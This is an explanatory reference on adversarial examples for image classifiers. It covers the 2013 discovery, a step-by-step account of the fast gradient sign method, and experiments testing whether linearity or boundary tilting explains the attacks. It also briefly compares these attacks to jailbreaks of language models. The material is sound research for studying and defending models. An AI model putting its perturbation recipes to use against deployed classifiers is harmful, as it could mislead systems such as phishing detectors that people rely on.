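# Simple attacks on image classifiers and what they taught: the fast gradient sign method, one-pixel changes, and rotations

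## How image classifiers are fooled, and how to tell whether an attack taught anything

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine learning model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004. Research on it grew into a large field after 2013, when a group from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal showed that the best image classifiers of the day had the same weakness.

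The first attacks on image classifiers needed heavy computation. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers found much simpler ones: a single step along a gradient, a change to one pixel, and a small rotation or shift of the picture. Some of these attacks changed how researchers understood why models fail, while others mostly added one more way to fool them. The same doubt about whether an attack teaches anything now applies to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

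### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. It outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class, which sum to 1 (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*). The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. The probabilities it gives an image depend on its weights, which are numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts.

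Training uses a score, called the loss, for how wrong an answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave "cat" only 0.1. The training algorithm calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the algorithm uses it to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

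An attacker can use the same method on the image. The attacker holds the weights fixed and calculates, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The result is the input gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images:

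- MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so that an image is a list of 784 numbers.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its usual benchmark version has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million training images.

### How large is a change?

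The perturbation is the change the attacker adds to the image. Researchers usually measure its size in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ0 size is the number of values or pixels that changed.

An image might be a strip of four greyscale pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Here are three ways an attacker might change it.

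| Change | New values | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Change the first pixel by 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slide the stripes along by one pixel | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The faint change to every pixel is the smallest of the three in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and the single grey pixel is the smallest in ℓ0. The slide is the largest possible change by all three measures, although a person would see the same striped pattern. ℓ2 size also grows with the number of pixels changed. Moving all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 size of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives only 1. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers fall back on these measures because one that matches human vision is hard to define.

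### What the attacker may do and know

A claim that a classifier is safe, or that an attack breaks it, means little without a threat model, which sets the rules for the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The capability is usually a cap on the size of the perturbation, written ε. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the amount of computation an attack needs, which matters a good deal for simple attacks.

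A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since an attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers still do much of their testing with white-box attacks, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, whereas a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

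With the rules in place, robustness becomes a quantity that one can at least write down. For an image x with the correct label y, it is the worst loss the attacker can reach within the cap:

max loss(x′, y), over all images x′ whose distance from x is at most ε,

averaged over many images. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody can usually compute this maximum exactly. Researchers run an attack and take the worst image it finds as an estimate, so a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. Random trials are no substitute. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of catching a failure, yet an attacker may walk straight to it.

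Carlini and colleagues also concede that limits on the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ0 size of a change to an image match real threats poorly. They defend these limits as a minimum test, because a model that fails under such a narrow rule will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

### The 2013 discovery and the "pockets"

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples as one of two odd facts about deep networks (the other concerned whether single units inside a network carry a meaning of their own). They picked an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 size that made the network give that label to x + r, while every pixel stayed within its legal range. That problem is hard to solve directly. In practice one minimises a sum of two terms,

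c · (size of r) + loss(x + r, wrong label),

and tries different values of c until r is as small as it can be while the network still answers wrongly. Each value of c calls for a full run of an optimiser, in this case L-BFGS, a standard method that takes many gradient evaluations per run.

The search reliably succeeded. On ImageNet the changes were too small to see, and the network called a whole column of altered photographs ostriches. Random noise did far less harm, so the damage depended on the structure of the change and not just its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while a network facing much heavier random noise still got 51% of the digits right.

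Two further results were harder to understand. First, an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture and networks trained on a separate set of images. This effect is called transfer. Second, the search fooled simple linear classifiers as well as deep networks, even though linear classifiers only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results.

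Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the space of possible images. These pockets are so improbable that an ordinary test set almost never lands in one, yet there is one close to nearly every image. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) recounts the analogy with rational numbers. There is a fraction as near as you like to any point on the number line, but the chance that a randomly picked point is a fraction is zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the speculation of this period, which was that the cause was the "extreme nonlinearity" of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). In an extremely nonlinear network,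 the effect of one pixel depends in complicated ways on all the others, so the boundary between classes could be full of tiny folds.

Barati and colleagues note that the guess did not explain why training should produce such pockets. It was also hard to reconcile with the linear classifiers, which have no folds. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper in November 2014, and the slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), show how unsettled the question was. Szegedy and colleagues had offered an upper bound on how much a network can stretch a small change as it passes from layer to layer. The slides call this unpersuasive, because such a bound describes the network as a whole and not its behaviour near a given image. One member of the group wondered whether the effect might be typical of spaces with very many dimensions,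 where most points lie close to some boundary. The slides also suggest trying the same search on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to see whether neural networks were especially vulnerable.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points, in which case a little random noise should return them to the correct class. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and added noise at many strengths, with 100 noisy copies at each. Small amounts of noise usually failed to correct the error. Escaping the adversarial region completely took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had led there. Adversarial images therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points, though these regions are less stable than those of the original images,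 which withstood even more noise.

That result counts against the rational-number picture, though it did not settle what the regions look like. *Multi-attacks* (2023) showed that a single perturbation, added to more than 100 different photographs, can make a classifier put each one in a separately chosen wrong class. If one perturbation can move n images into any combination of C classes, there must be roughly C^n different regions within reach, which is 10^100 for 100 images and ten classes. The calculation rests on a toy model, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that regions of error are small and very common, rather than rare as first guessed. This is compatible with the noise tests. Random noise also leaves the classification of ordinary images unchanged, even though a small change in the right direction would produce a wrong answer, because random noise hardly ever points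 in such a direction.

### What "simple" means

An attack can be simple because it takes only a few lines of code, because it needs little computation, or because anyone could make the change by hand with no knowledge of the model.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives figures for the second sense. On a 2015 laptop, one gradient step against a small MNIST network took 20 milliseconds per image, while the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used took over 4 seconds. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the gradient step took 180 milliseconds and the search over 50 seconds. The gradient step was faster, but its perturbations were four to five times as large in ℓ2 size on those two networks. Szegedy and colleagues had tried training a network on its own adversarial examples, but their search took several seconds per image, which was too slow for them to take the idea far.

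An attack can be simple in some of the three senses but not in others. A gradient step is short to code and quick to run, but no one could do it by hand, and it needs white-box access. Altering a single pixel takes no skill, though finding the right pixel may take a long search. Rotating a photograph is simple in all three senses.

Some real attackers also use simple changes. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. Knowing this is useful to anyone who runs such a detector, but an attack can be useful for defenders to know about without explaining anything about models.

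### Four questions to ask of an attack

The questions below are this reference's own and not an established standard in the field. The 2013 result serves as a first case.

1. Did the attack contradict or sharpen a belief? If everyone expects a model to fail in some way and it does, the attack adds a number and little else. In 2013 the networks generalised well to new images by every usual test, and it was natural to assume that an invisible change would not alter their answers. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong.

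2. Did it come with an explanation that could fail a test? Carlini and colleagues ask that a defence make claims which some experiment could contradict, and it is fair to ask the same of whoever explains an attack. The pocket idea was loosely put, but it did imply that adversarial images should be fragile, and Tabacof and Valle could check. An explanation that turns out wrong may still be worth more than none, since it tells others which experiment to run.

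3. Did it include a control that separates the finding from the trick? A success rate alone does not say what caused the success. Random noise did this work in 2013, because a network that survives heavy noise and fails under a faint, chosen change has a more specific fault than general sensitivity to bad images. The linear classifiers were a second control. They showed that depth could not be the whole cause, although many readers went on treating the weakness as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

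4. Did later training, evaluation or theory build on it? Citations are a poor guide here, since a paper can collect them as a curiosity. It counts for more if researchers changed how they train models, if a test became part of how they judge a defence, or if a theory had to account for the result. For the 2013 paper the answer took about a year to arrive, and it came from two of its own authors, Goodfellow and Szegedy, who rejected the explanation and kept the phenomenon.

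## The fast gradient sign method and the argument from linearity

An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier should therefore not change its output when a perturbation moves every value by less than that amount. They then showed that even a simple linear classifier may do so if the image has enough pixels.

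### A linear model with many inputs

For an image x with n values and a list of weights w, the score of a linear model is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the model picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. When the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes w·x + w·η. The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the task is to make w·η as large as possible without moving any value by more than ε.

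Each value contributes its own product, wᵢηᵢ, and no product affects another. The attacker therefore does best by moving every value the full distance ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

η = ε · sign(w).

The original paper prints this step without the ε, which is a slip, since the next step needs it. Every product now equals ε|wᵢ|. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by

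w·η = ε · m · n.

An attacker can lower the score instead by reversing all the signs. The cap ε on each value stays the same however many values there are, while the change in score grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The score depends on how well the image matches the weights, so a faint pattern that matches them perfectly can outweigh a much stronger one that does not.

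### Why random noise does so little

Take a linear model for the 784 values of an MNIST image, and suppose that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and that ε is 0.25. Each pixel then shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and all of them together shift it by

784 × 0.0125 = 9.8.

The probability of the correct class is usually computed from the score as 1/(1 + e^−score). A score of 5 before the attack gives a probability of 99.3%. The attacker lowers the score to −4.8, and the probability falls to 0.8%.

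Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each pixel. Every pixel still moves by 0.25, but about half the contributions are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is

√784 × 0.0125 = 28 × 0.0125 = 0.35.

A score of 5 typically ends up near 4.65 or 5.35, and the probability stays at about 99%. The noise would change the answer only if its effect on the score were more than 14 standard deviations from average. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 size and differ only in their pattern of plus and minus signs.

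This explains the result of the 2013 random-noise control. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change the answer is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the answer switches from one class to another) is nearly flat. For the ImageNet networks in the paper, √n is about 400. The paper also studied an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only by combining m randomly selected independent directions. Such an attacker should need a perturbation √(n/m) times as large as the smallest one that changes the answer. Across four pairings of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each, the measured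 sizes matched this prediction to within about 10% on average, even when m was a hundredth of n. The perturbation is then only ten times the minimum, so an attack can be mostly random and still work.

### What more pixels do

The product ε·m·n also gives the size of change an attacker needs in a larger image. The table keeps the weights at ±0.05 and the required shift at 9.8.

| Image | Values | ε needed | Typical shift from random signs of that size |
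|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| Photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0013 | 0.025 |

For the photograph, the change is about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. The calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as the image grows, but training does not guarantee this.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the effect of image size directly. They shrank the same pictures to four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. They then used a many-step gradient attack to find how large a change fooled each network on 90% of its images. The networks generally became easier to fool as the resolution rose, but the effect was much weaker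 than in the table. For one network, a ResNet-50 that classified pictures of vegetable seeds after a denoising step, the root-mean-square change per value fell from about 0.0084 to 0.0042 while the number of values rose 39-fold. The change would have fallen 39-fold if the weights had stayed the same size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the way people build networks.

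### From a linear model to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Engineers choose a network's parts partly for being nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit, the most common part, outputs a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both follow straight lines with occasional bends. Engineers also tune networks so that the older S-shaped units work mostly in their middle range, where the curve is close to straight.

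If the loss J is nearly linear around an image x, then a small perturbation changes it by about the perturbation times the slope:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the input gradient. This is the same problem as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution:

η = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In practice it takes four steps:

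1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run one backward pass to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Discard the size of each slope and keep only its sign.
4. Raise the value by ε where the sign is positive, and lower it by ε where the sign is negative.

The method discards the sizes of the slopes, so a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. This follows from measuring the perturbation by its ℓ∞ size. Once one pixel has moved by ε, moving the others by ε does not increase that size. An attacker with a cap on ℓ2 size would do better to move along the gradient itself. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) also describes one-step attacks of that kind.

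The method gives the worst possible perturbation within the cap for a linear model, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, because the slope can change between x and x + η. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was meant to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

Goodfellow and colleagues report that another one-step attack, "rotating x by a small angle in the direction of the gradient", also reliably produces adversarial examples. Here x is the list of pixel values, treated as an arrow in a space of 784 dimensions. Turning the arrow towards the gradient mixes a little of the gradient's pattern into the image and keeps the arrow's length the same. The digit stays upright, though the word "rotating" is easy to misread. Rotating the picture itself is a different attack, which researchers took up later.

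### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several models. One was a logistic regression model that only had to tell 3s from 7s. Another was a softmax classifier, which extends the linear model to all ten digits by computing one weighted sum per digit.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
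| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model, which got 1.6% of its 3s and 7s wrong before the attack, is the easiest case to understand. The gradient of its loss always points along the weights or directly against them, depending on the correct label, so the same pattern works against every 3 and its reverse works against every 7. Although this pattern is the most damaging possible, Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily see how it relates to the two digits.

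An ε of 0.25 is a visible change, because it moves every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, enough to turn patches of a black background dark grey. It is about four times the average change that the 2013 search needed on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate any change well short of half the range, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The altered digits are therefore adversarial examples in the sense used here, but they are not evidence that the networks fail under invisible changes of this kind. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale. Preprocessing had left the pixel values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

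In the paper's best-known example, the change to the image is invisible. GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This ε is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, measured on the scale GoogLeNet converts it to. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but Akhtar and Mian cite later ImageNet measurements by Kurakin and colleagues, who found error rates of 63 to 69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255. If the network were close to linear, a step 16 times as long ought to do far more damage. The narrow range of error rates suggests that the slope at the original image poorly predicts the effect of longer steps.

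### What the linear explanation predicted

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" before proposing a different one. The linear explanation was appealing partly because it tied together several facts. If adversarial examples arise because models are nearly linear and have many inputs, then shallow models should fail as well as deep ones, a single step that takes little computation should be enough to fool a network, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and they should transfer between models. Researchers already knew in 2013 that linear classifiers fail and that adversarial examples transfer, so the explanation had to fit those results. Its predictions about single-step attacks and broad regions were riskier.

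The derivation doesn't require a hidden layer, and the shallow softmax classifier did worse under FGSM than the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that critics were wrong to blame deep networks. A deep network can at least represent a function that stays flat around each training image and changes in between, while a linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere.

The success of a single step was new evidence against the older view that the loss bends sharply over tiny distances. If it did, the slope at one point would have been a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away, and FGSM should have mostly failed. FGSM also takes little computation, which made it practical to produce fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

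Mathematicians later proved a version of this for untrained networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step along the gradient, only about 1/√n as long as the input, is very likely to change the answer of a network with random weights. The proof held only for networks up to a certain width. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that limit and covered networks with more layers. Its proof requires the network to be close to linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. The weakness can therefore exist before training, though training may change how a network responds.

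### Broad regions

If the response is linear, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one changes the answer, so the attacker does not need to find an exact point. In the example with 784 pixels, an attacker who gets a quarter of the signs wrong still has 588 pixels shifting the score in the intended direction and 196 shifting it the other way. The score shifts by 392 × 0.0125 = 4.9, half the full effect. Random signs would typically shift it by 0.35.

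Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a maxout network by adding the FGSM perturbation to an image of a 4 and varying ε continuously from negative to positive values. The scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly with ε, with a few bends. Wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets, the answer would have switched back and forth as ε changed. The test covered only one image and one line through the space of images, but its result agrees with Tabacof and Valle's noise tests.

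The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) cite a count by Tramèr and colleagues, who found only about 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a perturbation fooled the network. That is far more than one, but still a small share of all the directions in an image.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions the region that a network assigns to a class spreads across. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, and repeated this many times. The resulting images spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread across about 10. They infer that almost any image lies close to the region of every class.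 This supports the idea that the regions are broad, but they could be broad for reasons other than linearity.

### Transfer and the evidence for it

The linear explanation of transfer is that two models that learn the same task well must pick up similar patterns, so their weights should point in similar directions. A perturbation that matches the weights of one model will then roughly match those of the other. As noted above, the attack keeps half its effect even when a quarter of the signs are wrong.

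That would explain why two models both fail, but not why they tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network compares the image with stored templates and responds strongly only when the image is close to one of them. If the proposal is right, the softmax classifier should agree with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network does.

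The softmax classifier did give the same wrong answer as the maxout network more often than the RBF network did, on 54.6% of these images compared with 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among images that both the maxout network and the model compared with it got wrong, the agreement was 84.6% for softmax and 54.3% for RBF.

The second RBF figure, 54.3%, is high for a model chosen because it is not linear, since two models would agree only about 11% of the time if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component, and note that it agreed with softmax about as often, at 53.6%. But some of the agreement may arise because certain digits look alike. A damaged 4 may resemble a 9 to almost any classifier, and the test did not control for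 this. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer, and the gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports that claim.

They also tested whether averaging several networks would cancel out the quirks of each one. They trained 12 maxout networks from different random starts and combined their answers. With ε = 0.25, adversarial examples made for the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. Examples made for just one member still produced 87.9%, so the networks evidently shared most of the weakness.

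Another rival idea was that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate the classes, not what real images look like. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model, which does learn the distribution of images, and the attack raised its error on MNIST from 0.88% to 97.5%. They acknowledge that another form of generative training might help.

### Models that are less linear

The explanation also implies that a model with a strongly nonlinear response should behave differently, and the RBF network did. FGSM with ε = 0.25 still gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered images. The maxout network had been 97.6% confident in its mistakes. The paper's summary calls RBF networks "resistant", which is generous because the network got more than half the images wrong. It did, usefully, lose confidence when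 an image moved away from the templates. Part of the lower error rate may also reflect the attack, since a single gradient step is a weaker test of a curved response than of a straight one.

Testing on pure noise shows a larger difference between the models. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a linear model should be confident about images that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a softmax classifier erred on 59.8%. The RBF network made no errors. Noise was harmless in the worked example because a modest amount of it was added to a real digit, whose contribution to the score stayed in place, whereas these images contained no digit.

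RBF networks generalise poorly, so they are not a ready replacement. A template responds to images close to it, and even a harmless change can move an image out of range. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine resistance to the attack with good generalisation by using deeper RBF networks and other models built from quadratic units. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that linearity makes networks both easy to train and easy to fool, and that avoiding this trade-off would require better methods for training nonlinear models.

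## Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

If networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to thousands of inputs, then a linear model with enough inputs should always be easy to fool, and a deep network should behave almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Researchers tested the first prediction in 2016 and the second in 2019, and neither held in its simple form. The proofs for untrained networks support a weaker version of the explanation.

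### A linear classifier that is hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. In their 100 by 100 pixel images, the left half was always random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, on 5,000 images of each class. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels of the right half about equally. An attacker can change its answer only by pushing the right half past mid-grey, which a person would also see as a different image. So a linear response and a large number of inputs are not enough to cause adversarial examples.

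Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that although the attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels n, the original score, w·x, may grow with n as well. If both grow at the same rate, larger images are no easier to attack.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and adding a little noise to every pixel. A linear SVM misclassified 2.7% of the test digits at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of them took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large digits have 51 times as many pixels.

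This was a favourable case for the objection, because enlarging a digit only adds pixels that resemble their neighbours. In general, whether the attacker benefits from a larger image depends on how well the weights match the image. If they match well, most of the products wᵢxᵢ have the same sign and the score grows in proportion to n, as the attacker's effect does. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products mostly cancel and the score grows only in proportion to √n, so the attacker's effect outgrows it. Trained networks probably fall in between, which would fit the modest effect of resolution that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured.

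Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the linear classifiers of 2014 had the same problem as GoogLeNet. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like meaningless noise on its own. The one that fooled logistic regression on 3s and 7s was easy to see, and they thought it looked much like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. They found it unsurprising that this kind of change could fool such a simple model.

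### Boundary tilting

An alternative explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Suppose the images are points on a sheet of paper, and the boundary between two classes is a second sheet that cuts through it. The second sheet has to cut the paper along the right line, but it can do so at many angles. If it lies nearly flat against the paper, it still separates the two classes, but a short step off the paper is enough to cross it.

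The effect is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Let b be the direction in which the two classes differ, and z a direction in which real images hardly vary. A boundary tilted by an angle θ has the weights

w = cos(θ) · b + sin(θ) · z.

An image on the sheet at a distance of 1 from the upright boundary is only cos(θ) away from the tilted one. That distance is 0.99 at a tilt of 9° and 0.16 at 81°. Tanay and Griffin calculated that only 0.2% of answers change between those two angles if the images follow a normal distribution whose variance along z is a millionth of that along b. The two classifiers would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary test set, although fooling the one tilted at 9° takes a perturbation six times as large.

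To look for tilting in practice, Tanay and Griffin then trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, and measured the angle between the learned weights and the difference between the two class averages. The angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. The weakly regularised SVMs overfitted their training data, and the perturbations that fooled them were faint and noisy, like those for GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin conjectured that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, and that the right kind of regularisation might remove them.

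One of their own results seems to conflict with that conjecture, because it shows that a strongly tilted classifier can still perform well on new images. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same spread before training, a common preparation step, the best SVM misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits but had a tilt of more than 85°. Rescaling magnifies pixels that hardly vary, so the classifier came to rely on them.

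Boundary tilting also can't account for every adversarial example. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples that stay on the sheet of realistic images. The theory keeps much of the linear argument. Every classifier in these experiments was linear, and one step along its weights fooled it. Tanay and Griffin added a condition on the weights. Small perturbations work when a classifier relies on directions in which real images hardly vary.

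### Counting the linear pieces of a network

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is made up of linear pieces. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every piece along a straight line between two images. For example, if a unit's input is −1 at the start of the line and 3 at the end, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along, and a new piece begins there. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives the exact pieces for the whole network.

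They used this on lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network got wrong. The lines crossed many pieces, although on a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They also crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio of pieces crossed in the adversarial direction to pieces crossed in a random direction was 1.36, with the middle half of the images between 0.99 and 1.76.

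Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the argument doesn't require the network to be exactly linear, since a line could cross hundreds of linear pieces that all have nearly the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradients along the rest of the line. These differed by more than 250% on average, and they concluded that a linear approximation describes the network poorly in these regions.

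Whether this refutes the first-order argument depends on what the argument has to predict. The exact change in the loss J over a step η is

J(x + η) − J(x) = the average of η·∇J along the line from x to x + η.

FGSM succeeds if the average slope of the loss along the step is large enough. This average depends only on the part of each gradient that points along the step. Suppose the gradient at some later point equals the original gradient plus a vector 2.5 times its length, at right angles to the step. The gradient has then changed by 250%, but the loss still rises just as fast along the step. The 250% figure also counts changes that make the slope along the step steeper, which would help the attacker.

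The experiment used only images on which FGSM had worked, so it could not show how often the first gradient is misleading. It did show that an attack can succeed even when the gradient changes greatly along the way. This rules out the strict form of the linear explanation and weakens the form that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, in which the network is close to linear over the whole step. The first gradient often gives a direction that works, but it does little to predict how the network will respond further along.

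Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to vary linearity directly. They trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. The accuracy curves for the different networks crossed repeatedly, so the amount of weight decay did not clearly determine how often the attack worked. But networks with less weight decay were more confident under attack. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that linearity makes mistakes more confident but perhaps does not cause them. Weight decay is a crude way to vary linearity, though, because halving all the weights of a linear model lowers its confidence and leaves it just as linear.

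A second experiment tested networks with a different output layer. Classifiers usually have to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes, so when one class loses probability, others must gain it. Networks without this constraint were less confident under attack. They kept more of their accuracy under weak attacks but lost more under strong ones. So some of the confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed to linearity may come from this constraint.

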